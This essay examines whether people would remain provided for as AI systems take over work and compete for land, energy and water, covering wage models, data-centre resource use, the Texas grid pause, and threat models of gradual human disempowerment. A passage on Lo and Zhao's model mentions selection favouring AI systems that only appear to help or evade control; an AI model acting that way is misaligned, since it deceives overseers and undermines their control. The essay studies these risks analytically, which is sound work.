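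This is a good reason to doubt that a stronger party always attacks a weaker one. Communication, in particular, is an advantage that bees and jellyfish lack. But intelligence may not make every option easier to the same degree. Avoidance requires somewhere else to go or something else to use, and farmland and fresh water are limited. Machines also have less reason to cooperate with people as they learn to do for themselves what people had been doing for them.

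Counting relationships is also misleading, because most species live where people don't or use things people don't want. Species that compete with people for land have done worse. Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated in 2018 that wild animals make up about 4 per cent of the total mass of mammals on Earth, people about 36 per cent and livestock about 60 per cent. People cleared forests for farmland, which took away animals' homes and food, even though they did not hate most of the animals they displaced. Critics therefore regard indifference as one of the main dangers of advanced AI.

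Livestock have fared much better in numbers because people need them. But farmers decide how they live and when they die, and many spend their lives in crowded sheds. When people stop needing an animal, its numbers can fall. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 but about 3 million by 1960, because tractors and cars had taken over their work and owners stopped breeding them. In 1863, when Butler compared people's future with that of horses, people still depended on horses for transport and farm work.

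## Trade and competition for energy, land and water

Salib and Goldstein expect human work to stay worth buying because of comparative advantage, a principle the economist David Ricardo made famous in 1817. A party has a comparative advantage in making a good if it gives up less of other goods to do so than its trading partner would. A machine can therefore be better than a person at every task without having a comparative advantage in all of them.

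### Trade with a machine that is better at everything

Suppose a machine can make 100 loaves or 50 blankets in a day, while a person can make 4 loaves or 1 blanket. The machine is 25 times as fast at baking and 50 times as fast at weaving. In the time it takes to make one blanket, the machine could bake 2 loaves and the person could bake 4. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in bread, and the machine has one in blankets.

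If a blanket trades for 3 loaves, both the person and the machine gain. The person bakes 4 loaves, trades 3 for a blanket and keeps one, whereas weaving the blanket would have taken all day and left no bread. The machine gives up 2 loaves to make the extra blanket and receives 3. If the machine became a thousand times faster at both tasks, it would still give up 2 loaves for each extra blanket, so the person would still have something to sell.

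Comparative advantage is a good answer to the claim that people would have no work at all, but it doesn't show that the work would pay enough to live on. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) points out that even with comparative advantage, wages could be too low to buy enough calories.

### Why the wage may not buy enough food

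A single machine's time is scarce, but if anyone can have more machines built, employers won't pay a person more than a machine costs to do the same work. The economist Korinek (2021) notes that this cost could be less than a person needs to survive.

Suppose the machine costs $20 a day to run, so that baking costs 20 cents a loaf. A person who bakes 4 loaves a day can earn 80 cents. That might be enough to live on, because machines also make bread cheap. Someone who lives on 3 loaves a day pays 60 cents for the baking, plus the cost of wheat and fuel.

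| Machine's daily cost | Wheat and fuel per loaf | Person's daily wage | Cost of 3 loaves | Can the person eat? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20 | 5 cents | 80 cents | 75 cents | Yes |
| $20 | 30 cents | 80 cents | $1.50 | No |
| $10 | 2 cents | 40 cents | 36 cents | Yes |
| $10 | 5 cents | 40 cents | 45 cents | No |

In all four cases, the person has a job and a comparative advantage in bread. Whether they can eat depends on the price of wheat and fuel relative to their wage. If growing numbers of machines bid for energy and for the land used to grow wheat, bread becomes more expensive while the baker's wage stays the same, as in Moravec's later forecast.

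### Korinek and Stiglitz on wages and rents

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, work out who gains when machines replace workers. In their model, output Y depends on capital K (such as buildings and tools) and on labour, which is the sum of human labour H and machine labour M:

Y = F(K, H + M)

The model assumes that human and machine workers are perfect substitutes, that doubling both capital and labour doubles output, and that competition sets wages equal to the output that one more worker would add.

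To see the effect, let output be the square root of capital times labour, a simple case that meets these assumptions.

| Economy | Output | People earn | Machines earn | Capital earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 people, 100 units of capital | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| The same, plus 300 machine workers | 200 | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| The same, after capital grows to 400 | 400 | 50 | 150 | 200 |

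When the machine workers arrive, output doubles but people's earnings halve. The owners of capital gain 50 without doing anything, so a tax that moved 25 from them to workers would leave nobody worse off. Once capital grows to match the larger workforce, wages recover, but people's share of output falls from a half to an eighth.

That recovery depends on being able to build more of everything except people, but nobody can build more land. Korinek and Stiglitz find that as workers and capital multiply on the same land, wages fall and landowners collect the gains. But a tax on land doesn't reduce the amount of land, so a government could in principle tax these gains and leave everyone better off without discouraging production. They caution that this solves the economic problem but not the political one.

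Korinek and Stiglitz also consider what happens if people cannot own the machines. At first, people benefit, because the machines are productive and mostly use things like silicon that few people need. As the machines multiply, they bid up the price of land and energy. People might then die out without starving, if enough couples decided that they couldn't afford the space and schooling for two children. This scenario is much more speculative than the wage model, and it assumes that machines don't find new supplies of energy. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that machines might find them, since people use only a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

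### How likely wages are to fall below subsistence

Barnett puts land into the equation directly. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can replace human workers in every task, including physical ones. Output is

Y = A LᵃKᵇWᶜ, where a + b + c = 1

Here L is labour, both human and machine, K is capital, W is land and A is the level of technology. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. The wage is what one more worker adds:

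wage = aA Lᵃ⁻¹KᵇWᶜ

With illustrative values of a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, the wage falls by 94 per cent if labour grows a thousandfold and nothing else changes. If capital also grows a thousandfold, the wage falls by half, and if technology doubles productivity as well, it doesn't fall. With these values, a shortage of factories and railways would hurt workers much more than a shortage of land.

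Barnett expects AGI to speed up innovation, which could keep wages high for years. He is more pessimistic about the long run because innovation has physical limits. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Growth must therefore slow eventually, but this calculation gives very little information about the next hundred years, the period his forecasts cover. His own guess, which is not a result of the model, is that wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

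His forecasts already allow for laws that protect human jobs and for customers who prefer a human nurse or teacher. Shorter-term models project milder effects. In the most extreme case in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, the AI company Anthropic's own modelling, wages for cognitive work in 2030 are 11.5 per cent lower than they would be without AI, while other wages grow faster than they would without it.

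A wage below subsistence also doesn't mean starvation if people have other income. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to be much better off under full automation because they will earn money from investments. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in this conclusion. People with nothing invested would not receive this income, and the *World Inequality Report 2022* estimated that the poorest half of the world's adults owned about 2 per cent of household wealth.

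### Whether people or machines own the land

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats people and machines alike. Both work, both use up resources to keep going, and both increase in number when they have resources to spare. As he says in Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity". The simplest version of his model is

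Y = Tᵅ(AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ)¹⁻ᵅ

T is the fixed supply of land or energy, Lₕ and Lₘ are the numbers of people and machines, Aₕ and Aₘ are their productivities, and α is the weight of land in production.

Suppose T is 100, α is 0.5, a machine is 10 times as productive as a person, and each person or machine uses up one unit of output. The model's long-run results then depend heavily on ownership.

| Who owns the land | People | Machines | What a person could earn by working |
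| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, with no machines | 100 | 0 | 0.5 |
| People, who also own the machines | 278 | 222 | 0.1 |
| Machines | 0 | 1,000 | 0.05 |

In this model, the same land and machines support either 278 people or none. Even in the economy with 278 people, wages are far below subsistence and people live mainly on the rent from their land, so ownership matters more than employment.

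In this model, more productive machines can be better for people than less productive ones. A machine only 1.5 times as productive as a person would add 0.75 units to the output of the human-only economy and use up 1 unit, so every such machine would leave less for people. A machine 10 times as productive would at first add 5 units. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) therefore describes unproductive machines as competitors and productive ones as symbiotic, but people benefit only if they own what the machines produce.

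If machines keep becoming more productive, Korinek finds that the number of people falls towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

- People keep all the property, so that machines receive only their upkeep.
- Machines have no use for the land, energy or other fixed resources that people's goods require.
- Machines need something that only human labour can produce.

Butler relied on machines' need for human labour, which may not last. The condition about fixed resources is also doubtful, because machines would have a use for most land that gets sunlight. The remaining condition is property, which is a problem for Salib and Goldstein because they want AI systems to have the right to own it. They would reply that denying AI systems property could provoke a conflict that makes everyone's property worthless. One compromise would be to let AI systems earn and spend money but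 not buy farmland or permanent rights to water.

### What happened to working horses

*The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (Korinek, 2019) uses people and horses as its example of two kinds of worker living in symbiosis. They depended on each other for centuries, until tractors made horses useless on most farms. Korinek quotes the economist Wassily Leontief, who predicted in 1983 that human workers would lose their importance in the same way.

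Comparative advantage did not prevent tractors from replacing horses. Even in 1950, there must have been some task at which horses were least inferior to tractors, but that work was worth less than the hay the animals ate, so owners stopped breeding horses.

Tractors ran on petrol and diesel, so they didn't displace horses by bidding up the price of oats. As they spread, they freed the land that had grown horse feed, which was roughly a quarter of US cropland around 1915. The displacement of horses supports Barnett's claim that a worker's output can fall below the cost of upkeep, but it is not evidence that machines would take the land that grows people's food.

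Horses also owned nothing. Everything a horse produced went to its owner, who decided whether it ate or had foals. If horses had owned the farms, tractors would have raised their income, because the same fields would have produced more with less work. People who own land or shares could benefit from AI in the same way, and people who can vote can also demand a pension. Someone who owns no property and lives in a country without elections is much closer to the position of the horses.

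### One hectare of wheat or solar panels

A hectare of American farmland illustrates how the bidding might work. According to the US Department of Agriculture, farmers harvested about 3.5 tonnes of wheat per hectare in 2024 and sold it for about $200 a tonne, or about $700 per hectare. At roughly 3,400 kilocalories a kilogram, that wheat contained 11.9 million kilocalories, enough to feed about 15 people for a year at the 2,100 kilocalories per person per day that aid agencies use for planning.

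Mark and Greta Bolinger estimated in 2022 that US solar plants whose panels follow the sun generate about 394 megawatt-hours (MWh) per acre each year, or 970 per hectare. At $40 per MWh, close to the average US wholesale price in 2024, a hectare's annual output is worth about $39,000, more than fifty times the value of the wheat.

This comparison exaggerates the pressure on farmland, because most of the $39,000 pays for panels, wiring and interest. The rent each user can pay is a better measure. US cropland rented for an average of about $400 a hectare in 2024, and solar developers have often offered farmers around $2,500, so they still outbid wheat growers, but by about six times.

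Suppose the 15 people who eat the wheat own the hectare. They can lease it to the developer for $2,500, buy the same amount of wheat for $700 and keep $1,800. If wheat becomes too expensive, they can decline to renew the lease and go back to eating their own crop. If they instead rent the hectare for $400, the landlord can lease it to the developer, and they lose both their income and their food.

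If enough land went to panels, wheat would become scarce. Its price would have to rise by about $600 a tonne, to around $800, before a wheat grower could pay as much rent as the developer. A year's wheat for one person would then cost about $190 instead of $47. Most people in rich countries could pay that, but it is a quarter of the income of someone living on $2 a day.

Owners could also lose this protection by selling their land. Korinek and Stiglitz think people would be tempted to sell because machines may be more patient and able to pay more. They therefore suggest banning such sales, creating what they call a human "reservation", and giving people permanent rights to a share of energy or an income that rises with its price. They admit all this assumes very intelligent machines would respect property rights.

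Car fuel already competes with food for farmland. More than a third of US maize goes to make ethanol, mostly for cars, partly because federal law requires fuel suppliers to use biofuels. Some of that grain is left over as animal feed, which reduces the competition but doesn't end it.

### Electricity and household bills

The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, about 1.5 per cent of the world's consumption, and 485 TWh in 2025. Its 2025 report *Energy and AI* projected about 945 TWh in 2030, just under 3 per cent. Data centres also handle email, video and bank payments, so only part of this electricity is for AI.

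These totals are small compared with the land available. Supplying 945 TWh from solar plants like those in the example would take about a million hectares, or 0.06 per cent of the world's cropland. For the plants to occupy a tenth of the cropland, demand would have to grow about 165-fold after 2030, which would take nearly forty years at the 14 per cent annual growth implied by the IEA's projection from 2025 to 2030. Much of the electricity would also come from wind, nuclear plants, and solar panels on roofs and in deserts. Food shortages caused by solar panels are therefore not a near-term danger, but they could become one within decades if demand kept growing at that rate.

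Local shares are much larger. In Ireland, data centres used 22 per cent of metered electricity in 2024, according to the country's statistics office.

The evidence on household bills is mixed. PJM runs the grid for about 65 million people in the eastern United States and pays power stations to be available when demand peaks. Its independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres added $9.3 billion to these payments for the year from June 2025. That is about $140 for each person served, although businesses pay part of it. But researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, average electricity prices tended to rise less in US states where demand grew more.

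Both findings can be right. A grid with spare capacity can spread its fixed costs over more customers, which lowers the average price. Once capacity runs short, each new customer bids against the others, as in the imagined town.

### Water

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centres consumed about 66 billion litres of water on site in 2023, mostly for cooling. The whole country withdraws that much from rivers, lakes and wells in about 80 minutes, although users return much of what they withdraw. The power stations that supplied the data centres consumed roughly twelve times as much water.

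National totals are a poor guide to competition for water because moving water long distances is expensive. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used about 355 million gallons (1.3 billion litres) in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's water. Whether this harms residents depends on how much water the city has in a dry summer and who pays for new wells. Companies can cool their processors with much less water, but this usually takes more electricity.

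### What AI contributes to basic needs

The best measurements of AI's benefits come from medicine. A Swedish trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to ordinary breast-cancer screening or to screening in which AI helped doctors read the X-rays. Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary screening, and doctors had 44 per cent less reading to do. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI, which suggests that the time saved did not harm patients.

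Evidence from farming and energy is weaker because much of it comes from companies that sell or use the products. John Deere says its See & Spray machines, which use cameras to find weeds and spray only those, cut herbicide use by an average of 59 per cent in 2024. Using less herbicide saves money but doesn't necessarily produce more food. Google reported in 2016 that an AI system had cut the energy used to cool its data centres by 40 per cent.

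Cancers found early and electricity used can't be measured in the same unit, so there is no single balance of AI's benefits and its use of resources. But a program that reads X-rays or spots weeds needs very little electricity compared with the large language models behind much of the recent growth in data centres. A country could therefore limit that growth and keep many of the benefits measured so far, though it might lose others not yet measured, such as drugs that larger models help to discover.

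### The Texas grid pause

Today the bidders for electricity, land and water are companies, and governments can still refuse them. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered regulators to stop connecting new data centres to the state's main grid until they had audited the projects' use of power and water. "Texans must come first", he wrote (quoted in Jacobs, *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*). Large users had asked for 474 gigawatts (GW), about 90 per cent of it for data centres (Texas Public Radio, *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers*, 2026). The grid's record demand, set on 22 July, was 91 GW (Casper, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*, 2026).

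Many of these requests will never lead to a finished project. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that ERCOT, the grid operator, left 302.2 GW of projects out of its first study and provisionally placed 66.4 GW in its top tier. But the top-tier projects alone would add almost three-quarters to record peak demand if all were built and ran at full power.

The pause also exempts projects with their own power supply, though a data centre that burns gas on site still competes for gas. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reports that about 300 large data centres could face delays. State environmental permits, which Abbott halted separately in September, resumed on 16 November, but National Law Review found no sign by 28 November that the grid pause had ended. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November, has promised her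 own moratorium.

In November, Texas regulators also proposed a contract under which a data centre would pay the full cost of the equipment that connects it to the grid. Households would not have to pay for that equipment, but their electricity prices could still rise if demand outgrows supply.

Korinek describes technology companies such as Google and Facebook as today's most tangible artificial agents because they absorb resources to maintain and improve themselves. The comparison helps show where the resources go, but it understates how much these companies still depend on customers, shareholders and permits. Jacobs reports that when Texas regulators asked 377 data-centre companies about their water and power use, only 28 replied. After Abbott made grid connections depend on answering, 95 per cent of the audited projects responded, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly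 disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT then asked more than 400 projects for permission to publish their answers, with no penalty for refusing, and only six had agreed by early December.

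## Whether provision would last when providers compete

Texas can put its residents ahead of its data centres for a few months without losing much, but a government that did so for a century might fall behind one that did not. Scientific American illustrated this worry in November 2023 with two imaginary nation-states run by AI. One devotes itself to satisfying its people's every desire, while the other spends less on its people and more on acquiring resources and improving its technology.

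### Two states run by machines

The argument runs as follows:

1. Machines do nearly all the work, so people contribute little to the economy.
2. Whatever a state spends on its people, it cannot invest in resources and technology.
3. The frugal state invests more, so it eventually becomes more powerful than the generous one.
4. It may then take over the generous state.
5. It does not need its own people either, so it may eventually dispense with them.

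Scientific American notes that the rivals need not be states, because the argument depends only on competition, and it advises people to try to stay economically relevant.

The second premise is false today because healthy and educated people produce more, so spending on schools and hospitals is an investment. It becomes true only as machines take over people's work.

A simple model shows how much difference generosity could make. Suppose a state's output grows at the rate

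growth = r(1 − s)

where r is the rate at which it would grow if it invested everything, and s is the share of output it spends on people. Let r be 10 per cent a year. If the generous state spends 20 per cent of its output on people, it grows at 8 per cent. If the frugal one spends 1 per cent, it grows at 9.9 per cent. With equal starts and continuous growth, the frugal state's economy after a century is larger by a factor of

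e^((0.099 − 0.08) × 100) = e^1.9 ≈ 6.7

With an r of 3 per cent, the factor would be only about 1.8.

But slower growth alone does not hurt anyone in this model. After a century, the 1 per cent of output that the frugal state spends on its people is worth about 200 times its entire output at the start. After about 158 years, its people receive more in total than the people of the generous state. The frugal state's people are in danger only if their government ends this spending, and competition gives it little reason to do so. Cutting the spending from 1 per cent to nothing would make the state only about 10 per cent larger after a century. A state that had already defeated its rivals would not need that advantage. So the last step of the argument is weaker than the third, and the greater danger to people in the generous state is conquest.

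### If people's needs stay the same

The model also assumes that spending on people grows as fast as output. Basic needs don't grow that fast, since a person can eat only so much. Suppose instead that each state spends a fixed amount on people, equal to 20 per cent of initial output in the generous state and 1 per cent in the frugal one, and invests the rest.

| Years | Frugal state's relative size, if shares are fixed | Frugal state's relative size, if amounts are fixed | Share the generous state spends, if amounts are fixed |
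| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 1.21 | 1.14 | 8.4% |
| 20 | 1.46 | 1.20 | 3.3% |
| 50 | 2.59 | 1.24 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 6.69 | 1.24 | 0.001% |

If the amounts provided are fixed, the frugal state never gets more than about 24 per cent, or roughly two years, ahead of the generous one. Most of that gap opens in the first twenty years, so the pressure to neglect people is strongest early.

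Early on, however, states may still need people's work. The danger arises if machines replace people while the economy is still small. If output had already grown fivefold before machines replaced people, the generous state would spend 4 per cent of it on the same needs, and the frugal state could never get more than about 4 per cent ahead.

Costs might not stay fixed, because the population could grow or people could come to expect more than the basics. Land is a harder problem because, if machines bid for farmland, the cost of reserving it for people could rise as fast as the economy. The table's fixed-share column would then again be the better guide.

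### Law, treaties and a single power

States could agree on a minimum level of support for people, so that none gained by cutting it. Suppose a treaty required every state to spend 20 per cent of output on people, and one cheated by spending 1 per cent. After five years, its economy would be about 10 per cent larger than the others. The gap would grow slowly enough for inspectors to notice the cheating, and neglected people are harder to hide than a weapons laboratory. If the other states responded by cutting off trade, and this reduced the cheat's growth by two percentage points a year, it would no longer gain by cheating.

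A treaty of this kind needs somebody who wants to enforce it. If every government came to regard its people as a cost, they could all gain by abandoning the treaty together. So people would have to negotiate the treaty, and put people in charge of enforcing it, while they still controlled their governments. Scientific American points out that consistent rules across the world would take more coherence and foresight than people have shown on climate change.

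Countries with larger economies also don't always conquer smaller ones. Germany's economy is about fifty times the size of Luxembourg's, but alliances and trade have kept Luxembourg safe for eighty years. Such protection can fail, though, as it did when Germany invaded Luxembourg in both world wars.

A single dominant power would end competition between states and could support everyone at almost no risk to itself. But it could also neglect everyone, leaving people with no other country to flee to. Its companies and ministries might still compete for electricity and land, so some competitive pressure could remain.

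Competition can also protect people when providers need them, as airlines need passengers, but the people in the two imaginary states have no money that either government needs.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose this kind of leverage without a war or a plot by machines, even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humans could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small decisions, each of which makes sense to the company, voter or official who makes it.

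The argument starts from the claim that these three systems serve people fairly well partly because they cannot run without them.

| System | What people contribute | How this protects them | What could replace them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economy | Labour, which earns about 60% of US output, and consumer spending, which makes up about 70% | Companies have to hire people and make what they want to buy | AI workers, and AI systems that buy from one another |
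| Culture | They create ideas and pass them on | An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them | AI systems that write and spread ideas |
| State | Taxes, soldiers and officials | Rulers need people's cooperation and fear revolt | Taxes on AI profits, and automated police and armies |

Companies would replace people with AI to keep up with competitors, and this could lead to further replacement. A student who expects AI to take over accounting may not train as an accountant. Firms then find fewer accountants to hire, so they buy more AI systems. Taxes can add to the pressure to replace people if an employer pays payroll tax on a person's wages but not on an AI system doing the same job.

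Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, but most economic activity serves other ends and they can no longer direct it. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs. AI systems might outbid them for land and energy, or companies might let the supply chains for human goods decay because selling to machines was more profitable. Entertainment could still be almost free even if people didn't have enough to eat.

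Moravec's remedy was to tax the robot companies and pay everyone a pension. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which maps how automation could leave people unable to afford to survive, likewise concludes that much of the protection has to come after AI has spread, by ensuring that people's needs are met. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that this moves the problem from the economy to the state. A government that depends on taxes from workers has to keep them productive and reasonably cooperative, but if it taxes machines and pays people instead, it has power over their income and they have little to withhold in return.

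This is a good objection to relying on pensions alone, but it doesn't make pensions a mistake, because people with no work or property may go hungry without them.

### Ownership, votes and resistance

Owning the machines might not be enough for people to keep their influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite a reply by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that ownership does not preserve power during rapid growth. His example is the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite its initial wealth. But few aristocrats went hungry, so the example is better evidence of relative than of absolute disempowerment.

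Suppose people own half of all wealth, and machine-run companies that nobody controls own the other half. People spend part of their returns, so their wealth grows at 7 per cent a year while the companies' grows at 10 per cent. After a century, people's share has fallen to about 5 per cent, but their wealth is about 1,100 times what it was. They are well provided for if food and housing have stayed cheap. But if the price of land has grown as fast as the companies' wealth, people can afford 95 per cent less land than before. Owning farmland directly would protect them from this better than owning shares.

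Votes have the advantage of not depending on what a person earns. Pensioners do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend roughly 8 per cent of national income on public pensions. This counts against the claim that states look after only the people they need. But pensioners have working relatives, and most workers expect to retire, so taxpayers have their own reasons to support pensions. Nobody has seen how a democracy would treat its voters if hardly any of them worked.

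Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to survive but to matter less. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing laws mean, until voters could no longer tell who was making the decisions. Automated police could also make protest and revolt less effective.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account lets society slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. It includes feedback that makes matters worse but leaves out feedback that would slow the slide, such as social movements and political conflict. Jedlička adds that expectations can change events. Depositors who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money, which makes it fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their livelihoods may organise against it long before it can. The Texas pause is a small example of this.

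Jedlička is right that current trends do not make disempowerment inevitable. But opposition has to come early enough, because strikes are powerful only while employers need the strikers, even though people can still vote after losing their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues agree that people can intervene now, and suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of important decisions and tracking AI's share of the economy. They also think companies will be tempted to get around rules that sacrifice a lot of profit, and that countries acting alone may lose ground to others. They therefore regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, and think nobody yet has a plausible plan for preventing disempowerment altogether.

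### What oil states suggest

Some governments already depend on income that requires little work from their citizens. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government depends heavily on payments from abroad, usually for oil or gas. Kulveit and colleagues use such states as a precedent for governments that would depend on taxes from AI.

Kuwait is an example of how a group can lose political influence. Before oil, its ruling family depended partly on revenue from merchants, who expected a say in government in return. The political scientist Jill Crystal has argued that oil income freed the rulers from this dependence, and that the merchants in effect traded political influence for a share of the wealth.

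| Country | Politics before oil | What happened later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Norway | An established democracy | Universal health care, a large public savings fund and continued democracy |
| Kuwait | A ruling family that relied partly on merchants | Free health care and many government jobs for citizens, but in 2024 the emir dissolved parliament |
| Equatorial Guinea | A dictatorship | Great wealth for the rulers, while about half the population lacked safe water nearby, according to Human Rights Watch in 2017 |

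Oil money therefore doesn't determine whether people receive what they need. Norway had accountable institutions before it found oil, which may be the most useful lesson for AI. Kuwait's citizens are well supplied but have limited political power, which resembles relative disempowerment. They are only about a third of the country's residents, and foreign workers don't receive the same benefits.

Three countries are too few to establish a general rule, and larger studies have produced conflicting results. In 2001, Michael Ross found in data from 113 countries that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on resources did not generally make them more authoritarian. Countries with different amounts of oil also differ in many other ways, such as how their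 rulers first came to power.

Oil states still need people. They employ engineers, soldiers and police, and they sell their oil to economies full of human consumers. A government with capable machines might need none of these people, so the danger may be greater than in oil states.

### When helping people pays

Scientific American advises people to stay economically relevant, which they might do by providing services that would still be useful to machines, such as repair. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI systems that sometimes fail all at once because copies of the same system share software and hardware. In the model, people can then restore the copies that have been helping them.

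Each copy of an AI system either provides a service to people or uses everything it earns to make more copies. Providing the service takes resources that could go into making copies, so copies that never help have an advantage in normal times. If helping makes people healthier and richer, and they then support all AI systems equally, the copies that never help benefit just as much. Helpful behaviour spreads only if people direct their support towards the systems that help.

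When restoration is the only thing people offer, selection favours a population in which the share of helpful behaviour is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − a + h) / (2a − 1)

with f set to 0 if the result is negative and to 1 if it is above 1. The symbols mean the following:

- p is the chance of a shared failure in each round of training and deployment.
- c is the share of its earnings that a copy gives up by helping.
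- a is people's accuracy, meaning the chance that they restore a helpful copy. They mistakenly restore an unhelpful one with probability 1 − a. The formula requires a to be above 0.5.
- h is the system's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of what people could do for it.

The table uses a 2 per cent chance of failure and a 10 per cent cost of helping.

| People's accuracy | Self-repair, relative to human repair | Helpful share that selection favours |
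| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | None | 20% |
| 95% | None | 15% |
| 95% | 10% | 4% |
| 85% | None | 0% |
| 100% | 21% | 0% |

Even with perfect accuracy and no self-repair, selection favours systems that help only a fifth of the time, because helping works like insurance against a rare event. Once a system can do about a fifth of what people could do to restore it, selection favours not helping at all.

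Regular payment works much better. If people also give helpful systems extra resources in normal times, selection favours helping all the time provided that

(2a − 1)B ≥ c

where B is the reward as a fraction of a copy's normal earnings. With 95 per cent accuracy and the same cost of helping, a reward of about 11 per cent is enough. The condition resembles Hamilton's rule for kin selection, with the accuracy term in place of relatedness. It suggests that people should pay for good service continually and not count on machines needing a rescue.

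Lo and Zhao describe several ways in which the incentive could disappear:

- **Investment in self-repair.** If a system gets more protection by spending its earnings on its own recovery than by helping people, selection switches abruptly from helping to self-reliance.
- **Growth in numbers.** If people can restore only a fixed amount, doubling the number of copies halves the help available to each. With perfect accuracy, a doubling that raised h from 0.1 to 0.2 would cut the helpful share from about 10 per cent to less than 1 per cent.
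- **Free-riding by people.** Checking which systems help takes effort, and people who never check can enjoy the benefits. If too few people check, accuracy falls and helping stops.

Free-riding is probably the easiest of these to prevent. In the model, checking is an inherited trait, but a government could pay inspectors out of taxes, as it does for food safety. Punishment is less reliable. Lo and Zhao find that heavy penalties combined with imperfect checks can favour systems that only appear to help or that evade control. Helpful behaviour imposed by restricting AI may also fade once the restrictions end.

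In the model, selection can also favour some helpful behaviour while the human population still declines, because unhelpful copies do more harm as they multiply. But if AI systems cannot restore themselves at all, they decline along with the people who repair them, so they cannot drive the human population to zero. This supports Butler's hope that machines would have reason to look after the people who kept them running, though this dependence might not keep those people numerous or well fed. These results depend on the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured values such as h for real systems.

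### Humans and AI as one evolutionary individual

People and machines would depend on each other more deeply if their reproduction were tied together. The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg proposed in 2025 that humans and AI could become a single evolutionary individual, a unit whose parts reproduce together so that natural selection acts on the whole. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), people in such a union might provide energy and reproduction while AI served as its centre of information. Hochberg considers this "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because the members of earlier evolutionary mergers also lost autonomy, and those mergers produced more complex and stable forms of life.

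Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, explains how humans and AI could begin to evolve as a unit. If the law required everyone to carry an AI device and required parents to copy its contents to their children's devices, children would inherit both their parents' genes and their parents' AI. Pairings of person and device that led to more children than others would then become more common.

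An experiment with bacteria illustrates how selecting among partnerships can keep one partner from displacing the other. Researchers in Rainey's group grew red and green bacteria together in 60 small wells, where the green cells grew faster. When they repeatedly used the 30 wells with the most even mix to start the next 60, both colours survived for 35 rounds. When they chose wells at random, green took over. But the researchers imposed this selection from outside, and somebody would likewise have to decide which partnerships between people and AI should continue. The two kinds of bacteria also differed only in their fluorescent marker, while people and AI differ much more.

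Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, distinguishes three routes.

| Route | How AI persists | Does the human–AI pair reproduce? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lasting infrastructure | People update it, and it shapes how they live and reproduce | No |
| Independent AI lineages | AI systems copy themselves and form partnerships with people | Possibly, if their reproduction becomes linked |
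| Inherited AI | Parents pass it to their children | Yes, if the rule of inheritance is reliable |

Today's language models fit the infrastructure route best. The inheritance route would be slow, since ten human generations take at least 250 years, and voters could repeal the law long before then.

Companies could change faster. Rainey's 2026 essay describes a business that stores its routines, knowledge and decision-making methods in an AI system. Its owners could copy that system to start a new business and hire new people. Selection could then act on businesses and their AI together. People would keep their jobs to the extent that they followed the system's routines. This scenario is more plausible than inherited devices because companies already copy successful methods, but it would give a business reason to support only the people it employed.

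### What happened to mitochondria

The closest precedent is the merger that produced mitochondria, the structures in human cells that release most of the energy in food. Well over a billion years ago, a bacterium began living inside another microbe. The bacterium's descendants became mitochondria, and the host's descendants became complex cells, including those of all plants and animals. Both lineages have flourished, so merging can protect a partner for a very long time.

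But the mitochondria lost most of their independence. They cannot live outside the cell, and in humans they keep only 37 genes, while the nucleus holds the instructions for nearly all their proteins. Rainey warns that people could end up in the same position, "essential but subordinate", even though they created AI. Selection would favour whichever arrangement made the whole more successful, regardless of which partner came first.

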